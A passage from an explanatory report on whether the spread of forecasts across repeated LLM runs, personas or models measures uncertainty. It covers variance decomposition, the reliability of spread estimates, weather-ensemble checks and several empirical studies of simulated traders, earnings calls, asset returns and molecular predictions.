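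A persona may add little spread unless it comes with information about the person. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared the spread across these personas with the spread across the real officers who answered the same survey in the same quarter. For officers answering for the first time, the model had a company profile and web search, and its spread was 26% of the human spread. For officers whose earlier answers were in the prompt, it was 90%. Most of the spread therefore came from the officers' earlier answers, and much less came from telling the model to play a different executive.

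Different models can disagree about what a question means. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that seven models gave to 1,946 company earnings calls on qualities such as sentiment and political risk. In one call, the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored its political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen scored it at 0.00, although both mentioned the tariffs in their explanations. They disagreed about whether tariffs count as political risk, so more information about the tariffs would not have brought their scores closer. Forecasters can likewise disagree about what would make a question resolve "Yes".

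A precise definition doesn't always reduce disagreement. When the researchers asked models to count specific items, such as names, dates and percentages, the models' median counts ranged from 12 to 100. The disagreement was also unrelated to the models' stated uncertainty. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 overall, 0.48 on calls where both reported at least their usual confidence, and 0.33 under the strictest confidence cutoff.

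### What more runs change

If one agent's forecasts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The ten inflation forecasts in the introduction have a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, so their average of 31% has a standard error of 1.8 points. With a hundred runs, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

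As the number of runs grows, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value instead of shrinking. That value depends on the question, model, prompt, temperature and search tools. Someone who reports "31%, give or take 0.6 points" after a hundred runs has measured the model's average answer precisely, but the event may still be far more or less likely than 31%.

The fixed value can differ widely between systems for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) reports the standard deviation of predicted user ratings over six runs of several open models. It varied between model families, partly because the researchers used different sampling settings, including a temperature of only 0.01 for the Llama models. It also tended to change with the prompt format. A standard deviation of 3 points from one system and 6 from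 another therefore doesn't show that the second is less certain.

For plain "Yes" or "No" answers, the spread contains no information beyond the average. If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, and a share $p$ of the answers is "Yes", the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

Every set of yes-or-no answers that is 30% "Yes" has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. The standard deviation of stated probabilities is more informative, because it can be anywhere from 0 to 46 points when the average is 30%.

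### Splitting the total variance

Suppose several agents forecast an event, with probabilities $p_k$ that average $\bar p$. If one picks an agent at random and then draws "Yes" or "No" with that agent's probability, the answer has a variance of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This total has two parts. The average of $p_k^2$ equals $\bar p^2$ plus the variance of the $p_k$, and therefore

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)+\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2 .$$

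The first part is the uncertainty that the agents express in their own forecasts, on average. The second is the variance between their forecasts.

| Forecasts | Total variance | Average of $p(1-p)$ | Variance between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The ten inflation forecasts | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.003 |

The total variance depends only on the average forecast, so it is the same for the first two groups, which have the same average. Disagreement changes only how that total is divided. It accounts for none of the variance in the first group and 64% in the second. For the inflation forecasts it accounts for just over 1%, even though they range from 22% to 41%.

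Research on machine-learning uncertainty often calls the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defines the two this way for each possible outcome. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the first part is called aleatoric because it comes from noise and ambiguity in the data and would remain even if the model had more data.

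These names depend on an assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) treats the event as having an unknown true chance and uses a distribution to describe what that chance might be. For a group of agents to stand in for this distribution, each forecast has to be a possible value of the true chance given everything anyone could know today, and the share of agents who give each value has to match how plausible that value is.

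Language-model agents can easily fail both conditions. When ten agents all give 50% for the unread inflation report, the formula puts the whole 0.25 in the aleatoric part, although the uncertainty is epistemic. A higher temperature may spread the forecasts further apart without changing their average, which moves some of the total to the epistemic part although the agents have the same information. The formula is always true, but "average variance within agents" and "variance between agents" are safer names for its two parts unless there is a separate reason to believe the assumption.

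One "Yes" or "No" answer per agent is not enough to separate sampling noise from disagreement. If half the agents have a 10% chance of answering "Yes" and the other half a 90% chance, about half of the answers will be "Yes", just as if every agent had a 50% chance. Ten answers from each agent would reveal the difference, because in the first case most agents would almost always give the same answer.

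### How well ten runs measure the spread

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is only a rough estimate. For forecasts that are roughly normally distributed, its relative standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}} .$$

The standard error of a standard deviation estimated from repeated runs is 50% of its value with three runs, 35% with five, 24% with ten and 13% with thirty. Reducing it to 10% takes 51 runs. The inflation forecasts' standard deviation of 5.8 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 11 points. Occasional extreme forecasts make the estimate even less reliable.

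Comparing the spread of forecasts on two questions is even harder. If a model makes ten forecasts on each, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. Spreads of 5 points on one question and 8 on another, each from ten runs, therefore give little reason to think that the model's forecasts are less settled on the second.

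### Several models with several runs each

Measuring disagreement between models requires several models, each run several times on the same questions. The prompt and documents should also be the same, unless the study is also meant to measure their effect.

Suppose five models forecast an event five times each. Within a model, the runs have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the five model averages have a standard deviation of 6. Some of those 6 points are sampling noise, because each average comes from only five runs. Five copies of a single model would have averages that differ by about $8/\sqrt5$, or 3.6 points. The noise has to come off the variance:

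$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{models}}=s^2_{\text{averages}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{n}=6^2-\frac{8^2}{5}=23.2 .$$

The square root is 4.8 points, which is the estimated disagreement between models. If the averages had differed by only 3 points, the estimated variance would have been 9 − 12.8 = −3.8. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, meaning that the data show no disagreement beyond the noise. The 4.8 figure is rough because it is based on only five models.

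With one run per model, the standard deviation across models would be $\sqrt{23.2+64}$, or 9.3 points. Sampling noise would account for nearly three quarters of that variance, but a reader couldn't tell this from the five numbers alone.

The same two figures show how best to spend a fixed number of runs on the average forecast. If the models are typical of a larger group, the average of $M$ models with $n$ runs each differs from the group's average with a variance of

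$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{Mn} .$$

Ten runs of one model give a standard error of 5.4 points, while two runs of each of five models give 3.3 points. Adding runs of one model reduces only the sampling noise, so the standard error cannot fall below 4.8 points. Neither approach removes an error that all the models share.

A study with many questions can separate one more source of disagreement. Some models give higher probabilities than others to almost everything. This constant lean adds to the spread on every question, but it doesn't help to distinguish one question from another. The forecast of model $m$ on question $i$ in run $r$ is then

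$$x_{imr}=\mu+a_i+b_m+c_{im}+e_{imr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the question, $b_m$ is the model's lean, $c_{im}$ is the model's particular view of that question, and $e_{imr}$ is sampling noise. Disagreement about a question in particular shows up in $c_{im}$. With one run per model, $c_{im}$ and $e_{imr}$ always appear together and no calculation can separate them.

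*Same Text, Different Numbers* compared seven models' scores for earnings calls using one answer per model, so it can't fully separate sampling noise from disagreement. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, and some models scoring higher than others accounted for 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% combines sampling noise with differences in how particular models scored particular calls. All the models ran at temperature 0, which probably kept the noise low, but confirming that would require repeated answers from each model. The shares varied widely with the task. Differences between calls made up 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 4% for the share of words that were specific.

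Murphy's variance analysis also doesn't separate sampling noise from disagreement, although the data would allow it. Murphy analyzed the scores of twelve versions of the forecasting system on 400 questions, with five runs each. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variance and the version for 2.7%. Murphy describes the remaining 35.1% as variation between runs, but the analysis has no term for a version doing unusually well or badly on particular questions. Removing search, for example, hurts performance much more on market questions than on others, so some of the 35.1% must come from such differences.

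Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, with five versions of the prompt and eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated safety score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its effect varied between judges, which accounted for another 12.4%. A test of prompt wording on one model may therefore not apply to another.

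Repetition barely reduced the standard error in that study. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using the full set of prompts and repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. But Messing was estimating an average over 141 responses, which cancels most of the sampling noise even without repetition. The noise was large for individual responses, and someone forecasting a single event has no other items to average over.

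### Thirty simulated traders

Collodel (2026) tested the reliability of the spread itself in *Interpreting the Interpreter*. The study simulates financial traders' reactions to European Central Bank press conferences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a conference transcript and invents 30 traders, each with a level of risk aversion, one or two biases such as overconfidence, and a style of interpretation. It then gives each trader's forecasts of the three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates in the swap market. The standard deviation across the 30 forecasts measures how much the traders disagree.

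Collodel ran the simulation on transcripts of 293 conferences held between June 1998 and March 2026. The temperature was 1, so running it again on the same transcript gives different traders and a different standard deviation. He ran it ten times for each conference and averaged the ten standard deviations.

He measured reliability with a coefficient from psychology, where it shows how much a longer test improves on a shorter one:

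$$G(R)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/R} .$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the spread across conferences, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is its variance across repetitions for the same conference, and $R$ is the number of repetitions. A value of 1 means the measured differences between conferences are all real, and 0 means they are all noise. With one repetition, Collodel found values from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the term of the interest rate, and with ten the average was about 0.75.

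Even these values are somewhat too high. Collodel estimated $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ with the variance of the ten-run averages. That variance still includes a tenth of the noise variance of a single run, which he did not subtract, unlike in the example with five models. If every conference had the same true spread, his formula would still give a reliability of about 0.09 for one repetition and 0.5 for ten. A reported value of 0.75 means the variance of the averages is three times the noise variance left in them. Subtracting that noise leaves a ratio of two to one, or a reliability of 0.67. By this calculation, reaching a true reliability of 0.75 would take about 15 repetitions.

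The lowest single-run value, 0.1, is hardly above what noise alone would produce, although the measure's correlation with later market volatility suggests that it isn't all noise. One simulation therefore doesn't reliably show which conferences were contentious, even though it contains 30 traders. The standard deviation of 30 independent forecasts would have an error of only about 13%, but the model writes all 30 in one response, with the earlier ones in its context, so a response that begins with widely scattered forecasts may continue that way.

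Collodel also checked whether the results depend on the prompt, the model and the way the simulation creates its traders:

| What changed | Conferences | Measure | 3 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, in 15 versions | 30 | Reliability | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Model: Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude | 283 | Reliability | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Traders created before the model sees the transcript | 30 | Rank correlation with original spread | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

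The 15 prompts included small changes, such as "investment choice" for "trading decision", and some larger rewrites. Collodel ran each version only once, so these values include sampling noise, and he regards them as lower bounds. They are higher than the 0.1 to 0.5 for repeating a single prompt, though they should not be if they are lower bounds, possibly because the 30 randomly chosen conferences differed more from each other than the full set did. The reliability coefficient depends on the questions as well as the method, because the same noise matters less when the true spreads are far apart. A value from a set that includes the 2008 financial crisis may therefore not hold for a series of quiet meetings.

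The agreement between models is weaker than the table suggests. Leaving the noise in the averages matters more with three models than with ten repetitions. With three models, the formula would give 0.25 even if they had no common view of which conferences were contentious. Subtracting the noise lowers the three values to about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.26. These values still reflect sampling noise, because each model ran only once, and any tendency of one model to scatter its traders more widely at every conference. So a ranking of conferences from one run of one model is a poor substitute for a ranking from another.

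In the original design, the model reads the transcript before it creates the traders. If the statement is ambiguous, the model might create a more varied group, and the spread would then reflect the choice of traders rather than their reactions. To test for this, the alternative design had the model first create 30 traders from only the date and general economic conditions. A second prompt then gave it the fixed list and the transcript. The two designs put the conferences in a similar order, though the ten-year figure is based on only 17 of them.

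This makes it less likely that the choice of traders produces the result, but the spread could still come from the second stage, where the model wrote all 30 traders' forecasts in a single response to a prompt saying that they should not all expect the same direction or rate. Generating each trader's forecast in a separate call would be a stronger test, because the model could not then adjust one forecast to fit the others.

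Instructions and examples in a prompt can also change the size of the spread directly. When Collodel added the market's volatility around the previous three conferences to the prompt, the order of the conferences stayed similar, with rank correlations above 0.7. But the average spread fell by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for the three-month rate and by 5.5 for the ten-year rate. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the prompt several times to improve the results. One version specified a spread of 1 to 3 basis points after a clear statement and 8 to 15 or more after a very ambiguous one. A standard deviation produced this way is the model's rating of the text on a scale supplied by the prompt, which may be useful but does not measure disagreement between agents that reached their forecasts separately.

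### Why a stable forecast can have an unreliable spread

*CFOs Meet LLMs* seems at first to contradict Collodel's results. Graham and colleagues sent GPT-5.4 the same prompt three times for each of 6,075 survey responses by financial officers. About 96% of the variance in its optimism scores came from differences between cases and only 4% from differences between repeated calls. The average of the three calls had a reliability of 0.985, far above Collodel's 0.75 from ten repetitions.

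Graham and colleagues measured the reliability of the forecast, while Collodel measured the reliability of the spread. The optimism scores had a standard deviation of 16 points between cases, because the cases came from different companies and from good and bad years between 2002 and 2025. The average standard deviation of 2.2 points between repeated calls hardly matters next to differences that large. Many prompts also included the officer's earlier answers, which held those calls close together.

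That result doesn't show whether the model's forecasts varied more between calls for some cases than for others. The 96% figure implies that the typical variation between calls, averaged as a variance, was about 3.4 points rather than 2.2. The calls probably varied much more for some cases than for most. But a standard deviation from three calls has an error of about 50%, so those cases would be hard to identify from the data.

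The two reliabilities can be far apart. Suppose a model forecasts many events ten times each, and its average forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across events. The run-to-run standard deviation for a single event is about 5 points, and the true size of this run-to-run variation differs between events with a standard deviation of only 1 point.

| | Average forecast | Run-to-run standard deviation |
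|---|---|---|
| True differences between events | 25 points | 1 point |
| Error with ten runs | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Reliability | 0.996 | 0.42 |

Ten runs are more than enough to rank these events by probability, but most of the variation in measured spread between events is noise. Raising the reliability of the measured spread to 0.75 would take about 39 runs per event. Fewer would be enough if the true spreads differed more, as they might in a set that mixes nearly settled questions with open ones. A pilot study can estimate the reliability by running a sample of questions twenty times each, splitting each question's runs in half, and checking whether the questions with the largest standard deviation in one half also have the largest in the other.

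## Testing whether spread predicts error

If the spread across runs or agents measures uncertainty, the average forecast should tend to have larger errors on questions where the spread is wider. Testing this requires many resolved questions, each with several forecasts. For yes/no questions, the usual measure of error is the squared difference $(\bar p-y)^2$ between the average forecast $\bar p$ and the outcome $y$.

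The test should score the average forecast rather than individual runs. A single run's expected squared error includes the variance across runs, so individual runs score worse on questions with a wide spread even if the spread carries no information about the event.

### Why forecasts near 50% distort the test

A plain correlation between spread and squared error will usually be positive, because both depend on the average forecast $\bar p$. A calibrated forecast has an expected squared error of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.048 at 5%. Sampled forecasts also have more room to vary when they average 50% than when they average 5%, because they can't go below zero.

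Suppose a model's forecasts are calibrated and sampling noise shifts the log-odds on every question with the same standard deviation, 0.4. The spread in probabilities is then about $0.4\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the sampled probabilities.

| Average forecast | Spread across runs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 0.25 |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 0.16 |
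| 5% | 1.9 points | 0.048 |

The spread is proportional to the expected error, although the noise has nothing to do with the events. The average forecasts alone would predict the errors just as well, so a plot of error against spread would make the spread look like a better measure of uncertainty than it is. A fair test has to compare questions that have different spreads but the same $\bar p(1-\bar p)$.

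### A regression and a comparison of matched groups

One way to do this is to fit

$$(\bar p_i-y_i)^2=a+b\,\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)+c\,s_i+e_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the spread on question $i$ and $e_i$ is the part of the error that the regression leaves unexplained. If the forecasts are calibrated at every level of spread, $a$ and $c$ are 0 and $b$ is 1. A positive $c$ means that forecasts with a wide spread have larger errors than their averages imply.

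The other method does not assume a linear relationship. It groups questions by how far the average forecast is from 50%, so that 20% and 80% go together, and splits each group at its median spread. It then averages the squared error minus $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ within each half. If the spread adds information, this average should be larger in the half with the wider spread.

Both versions need a lot of data. Suppose events with an average forecast of 20% are split into a narrow-spread half and a wide-spread half, and that 20% of the events in the narrow half happen, compared with 28% in the wide half. The average squared error is then 0.048 higher in the wide half, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 440 questions in each half.

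Squared errors also can't reveal every kind of uncertainty. If events with an average forecast of $\bar p$ happen with frequency $q$, their expected squared error is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)+(q-\bar p)(1-2\bar p).$$

At 50% the last term is zero, so these forecasts contribute nothing to the test. At any other forecast, the expected squared error depends only on the average frequency of the events. If the forecast is 20% for a set of events, and half have a 5% chance and half a 35% chance, the expected squared error is 0.16, the same as if every event had a 20% chance. A wide spread could therefore correctly mark the events for which the model fails to separate 5% chances from 35% chances, and the test would not detect it. The test detects only whether forecasts with a wide spread are more miscalibrated on average.

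A forecast more accurate than the model's can partly replace the outcome. In the mixed set, an accurate market price would differ from the model's 20% by 15 points on every question, while in the other set it would match the model's forecast. A researcher could therefore test whether the spread predicts the distance between the model's forecast and the price in an active market. That distance is best measured in log-odds, because when probabilities are near 0%, both the spread and the distance are small in percentage points.

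### How weather forecasters check their spread

Weather services have used a similar test for decades. They run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an *ensemble* and each run a *member*. If the ensemble is good, the real weather looks like one more member drawn from the same distribution. Let this distribution have variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome differs from the distribution's centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average of $K$ members differs from the centre with variance $\sigma^2/K$. The expected squared error of the average is the sum of the two, so

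$$\text{typical error of the average}=\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{K}}\times\text{spread}.$$

For ten members, the factor is 1.05, so a spread of 2 degrees should correspond to a typical error of 2.1 degrees. Both are root-mean-square averages over many forecasts, because a single forecast can have an error of any size.

*Lost in Latent Space* (2025) credits this relation to Fortin and colleagues and notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast. An ensemble with a spread of 2 degrees every day would satisfy the relation if its typical error were 2.1 degrees, even though its spread would not distinguish settled days from stormy ones.

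Good weather models come close to the expected ratio. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50-member ensemble whose spread was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours, then too narrow, and later about right. The model's training loss compares the whole ensemble with the observed weather, so its members were meant to be interchangeable with the outcome. Chatbots are not trained to make their repeated answers meet that condition.

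A stricter check asks whether the errors are larger on the particular days when the spread is wide. One can regress the squared error, adjusted for the number of members, on the variance across members, which should give a slope of 1. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 forecasts that were perfect by construction and found that the slope fell well below 1 when the ensemble was small. Some days have a wide measured spread only because the few members happened to scatter, and on those days the errors are not unusually large. The expected slope is

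$$\frac{\text{variance of the true spread}}{\text{variance of the true spread}+\text{variance of the noise in measuring it}},$$

with both spreads expressed as variances. For one of their simulated settings, this gives about 0.24 with 11 members, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250. They also show how to estimate the expected slope from the members alone, so that a researcher can compare the observed slope with that value instead of with 1.

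The same correction matters for language models. In the earlier example of events forecast ten times each, only 42% of the variance in the measured spread came from real differences between events. A simple regression of error on that spread would give a slope 42% as large as the true one, which could easily go undetected in a small study.

### Why the weather relation fails for a single event's probability

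In the weather relation, the members and the outcome are all temperatures, but for a yes/no event the runs are probabilities and the outcome is 0 or 1. The ten inflation forecasts in the introduction average 31% with a spread of 5.8 points, so the weather relation would predict a typical error of about 6 points. The average's actual error will be 31 points if the event doesn't happen and 69 points if it does. If 31% is the correct probability, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.31\times0.69}$, or 46 points, however closely the runs agree.

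The relation between spread and error could hold if each run returned a simulated outcome, "Yes" or "No", instead of a probability. But the spread of these answers depends only on the share of "Yes", so the test would become an ordinary calibration test.

The relation from weather forecasting suits numeric forecasts, such as next year's inflation rate, better, but the runs still have to be draws from the range of possible outcomes. A model asked for its best guess will tend to give a number near the middle of that range every time. Ten such guesses may lie within 0.2 percentage points of each other even though inflation forecasts typically miss by a full point.

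### The economists' debate about surveys

Economists faced this problem with surveys of human forecasters, in which disagreement is easy to measure but uncertainty is not. In 1987, Zarnowitz and Lambros studied it using a US survey that asked economists for both a single forecast and the probabilities of various ranges. They compared the spread of the single forecasts with the uncertainty each economist expressed, and found that the spread tended to understate that uncertainty. For example, economists can all forecast 3% inflation while each thinks anything from 1% to 5% is possible.

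A simple model shows what the spread leaves out. Split each forecaster's error into a part that all share, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$, and a part of their own, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{own}}$. The shared part moves every forecast's error by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread, which depends only on $\sigma_{\text{own}}$. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ forecasters is

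$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{K}.$$

With ten forecasters and a shared error of 1 point, doubling the spread from 0.2 to 0.4 points raises the typical error of the average only from 1.002 to 1.008 points. The spread can predict the error only if the shared error tends to be large when the spread is wide. The weather relation is the special case in which the two variances are equal, which designers of weather ensembles work hard to achieve.

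According to Ramdowar's summary in *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), Lahiri and Sheng made the related argument in 2010 that disagreement misses some of the uncertainty that comes from future shocks affecting everyone. Glas found in 2020 that the relation between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the setting and the measures used. Many researchers still assume that disagreement signals uncertainty. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), which concerns the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, makes this assumption but allows that moderate disagreement may reflect a healthy variety of methods.

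Language models seem to share much of their error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so forecasts may have a narrow spread even when their error is large.

### A controlled test on asset prices

Ramdowar tested whether disagreement predicts error for forecasts of returns about three months ahead. The forecasts came from iPulse AI, an investment research platform whose parent company Ramdowar founded. They cover 232 assets, mostly shares, in four batches issued between April and July 2026, which gives 928 outcomes. Seven agents made each forecast, all using Google's Gemini models with different personas, including Sherlock Holmes and Niccolò Machiavelli. (For three of the personas, the forecast was an average of two versions.)

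At first, the spread seemed to predict error very well. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts in each batch into quarters by spread and compared the average absolute error of the agents' average forecast with that of a forecast of no price change.

| Spread across agents | Error of the agents' average | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
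| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Widest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

The error doubled from the quarter with the narrowest spread to the quarter with the widest, but so did the error of a rule that ignored the agents. The agents disagreed most about assets whose prices move a lot, which are hard for anyone to forecast. A reader could have identified these assets in advance from past prices. The rank correlation between the spread and each asset's volatility over the previous 60 trading days was between 0.56 and 0.69, depending on the batch.

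Past volatility has the same role here as $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ has for yes/no questions, and Ramdowar controlled for it in both ways described above. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility (on a log scale) went with errors more than 40% larger. The same rise in the spread went with errors 0.6% larger (95% interval from about 7% smaller to 8% larger). In the matched comparison, Ramdowar divided each batch into five groups by volatility and split each group in half by spread. The half with the wider spread had errors 1.0 point smaller (interval from 4.0 points smaller to 1.8 points larger). Neither result shows that the spread helps predict error once past volatility is known, though a modest effect could have gone undetected.

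Dividing the spread by volatility, intended as a correction, made it a worse predictor of error. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.5 points, compared with 15.2 for all forecasts, because dividing by a large volatility lowers the ratio for the riskiest assets.

Agreement about the direction of the price predicted accuracy only when Ramdowar averaged the agents' forecasts. The average had the right direction in 53% of cases when at least six of the seven agents agreed, and in 44% otherwise. The direction that most agents chose was right in 53% of cases when at least six agreed and 54% otherwise. The difference came from averaging, because when agents disagree, one large forecast can pull the average to the other side of zero from most of them. A study that tried only one way of combining the forecasts would have missed this.

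The main limitation is that the forecasts had almost no skill. Their correlation with the actual returns was 0.03, and the "no change" rule had a slightly lower error overall. The spread may be more informative for agents with more skill on some assets than on others. The four forecast periods also overlap, so a single market-wide movement could have affected most of the results.

### Evidence from forecasting questions

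The closest published test on yes/no questions about real events comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared three measures of uncertainty on their test questions:

- one minus the confidence that the model reported after giving its answer
- the variance across runs, with three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and ten of the open models
- the variance of the distribution from their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

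They ranked the questions by each measure and plotted the Brier score along the ranking, smoothing it over 300 questions at a time. Self-reported confidence had little relation to the Brier score. The variance across runs was more informative, but less so among high-variance questions. The Brier score rose most consistently with the calibrator's variance.

Dai and colleagues describe no control for the average forecast, so the confound could explain much of this. Most of their questions resolved "No", and a model that gives many of them 2% or 5% in every run will have a small variance and usually a small error. The confound would also explain why the variance was less informative when it was high. When the average forecast is near 50%, the runs can still spread further apart, but the expected error of a calibrated forecast can't rise above 0.25. Measurement noise could also contribute, particularly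 with three runs.

The calibrator's variance has an even closer connection to the average. For a single Beta distribution with mean $m$, it equals

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1},$$

so it contains the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast as a factor. The variance of the calibrator's mixture of Beta distributions also can't exceed $m(1-m)$. It may capture something more, since Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on human forecasts as well as outcomes. A fourth curve, with the questions ranked by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ alone, would show how much more.

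Simple baselines like this can be hard to beat. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had agents based on four models carry out tasks of up to 50 steps and report their confidence along the way. The reported confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The study tested stated confidence rather than the spread across agents, but a test of spread can mislead in the same way if it lacks a baseline.

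The shrinkage step in Murphy's forecasting system, described earlier, amounts to a controlled test of whether forecasts with a wide spread are more overconfident than the rest. The step would have helped if they were, but the tuning left it unused. This suggests that the spread was of no practical use in correcting those forecasts, though five runs give a poor measure of spread and the model saw market prices for many of the questions.

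### Simulated traders and market volatility

Collodel reports the most favourable results for spread. The standard deviation across 30 simulated traders, averaged over ten repetitions, had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the volatility of the two-year interest rate on the day after a European Central Bank press conference. The correlation was 0.46 for the ten-year rate and 0.38 for the three-month rate. Five simple measures of the text, such as readability and the share of hedging words, reached at most 0.23.

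Volatile days tend to follow one another, so Collodel also controlled for volatility in the three days before each conference. Past volatility alone explained 25% of the variance in later volatility, and adding the traders' spread raised this to 38%. The regression pooled three interest rates, and letting each have its own average level barely changed the coefficient on the spread. The traders' spread therefore contained information that recent market prices did not.

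Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used to simulate the traders, may have read about the market's reaction to older conferences during training. For conferences after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.43, based on 30 observations (three interest rates for each of ten conferences). If only the conferences count as independent, chance could easily produce a correlation that large. Pooling the rates may also have inflated the correlation, because longer-term rates generally have both a wider simulated spread and higher volatility than the three-month rate.

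These results don't show that spread predicts forecast error, because Collodel doesn't compare the two. He measures volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest rates and interprets it as a measure of how much real traders disagree. The correlation therefore suggests that simulated traders disagree more when real ones do. A test of forecast error would check whether the simulated traders' average forecast was further from the interest rate that followed after conferences with a wide spread.

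The March 2026 conference illustrates the difference. Rates moved far more than the simulated spread implied, mainly because a conflict in the Middle East had suddenly escalated, the kind of shared shock Lahiri and Sheng had in mind. The simulated traders had only the transcript, which did not mention the escalation, so the escalation could not make their forecasts differ.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* found no similar link. The seven models' disagreement about earnings calls was not significantly related to analysts' later forecast errors, disagreement among analysts, trading volume, or the variance of the share price around the announcement. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement came from the models rather than from ambiguity in the calls. The models could interpret a term such as "political risk" differently, whereas Collodel's traders all came from one model and forecast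 the same interest rates. Whether spread helps predict error may therefore depend on the study's design.

### Predicting the properties of molecules

Spread can also be tested against error on numerical predictions in chemistry, where the error has no upper limit and there is no confound at 50%. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict properties such as how well a molecule blocks a viral enzyme. The prompt contained 30 to 1,000 molecules with known values. In three separate calls for each new molecule, the model gave a prediction and a standard deviation for its uncertainty.

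Busch and colleagues then compared how well the stated standard deviation and the spread of the three predictions ranked the errors. Six of the seven models appeared to have memorised values from one of the four datasets, a set of solubilities called ESOL. On the three clean datasets, the spread did better in only 8 of 126 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, compared with 24 of 42 on ESOL.

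Memory explains the contrast. A model that recalls a published value tends to repeat it and to be right, so the error tends to be small when its calls agree. On ESOL with 976 examples, Sonnet 5.5 gave three identical predictions for 38% of the molecules whose values at least one model could recall and for 18% of those whose values no model could recall. In that setting, the rank correlation with the error was 0.65 for the spread and 0.40 for the stated uncertainty. On the clean data, combining the two typically brought no improvement.

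The stated uncertainty correlated only modestly with error, with rank correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The comparison also puts the spread at a disadvantage, because a standard deviation from three calls is very noisy, and in some combinations up to a third of the molecules had a spread of exactly zero. More calls might have narrowed the gap between spread and stated uncertainty.

These results seem to contradict those of Dai and colleagues, who found the variance across runs more informative than stated confidence, but the models in the two studies were reporting different things. A standard deviation for a molecule's solubility has a clear meaning, while it is less clear what a model should report when asked how confident it is in a forecast of 30%. The confound also made variance look more informative in the forecasting study. For forecasts of future events, the clean datasets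 are probably the better guide, since a model can't have memorised an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

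## Why agents can agree and still be wrong

An error that all the agents share does not increase the spread of their forecasts, as in the surveys of economists described earlier. How much this matters for language models depends on how much of the agents' error is shared.

### What ten agents are worth

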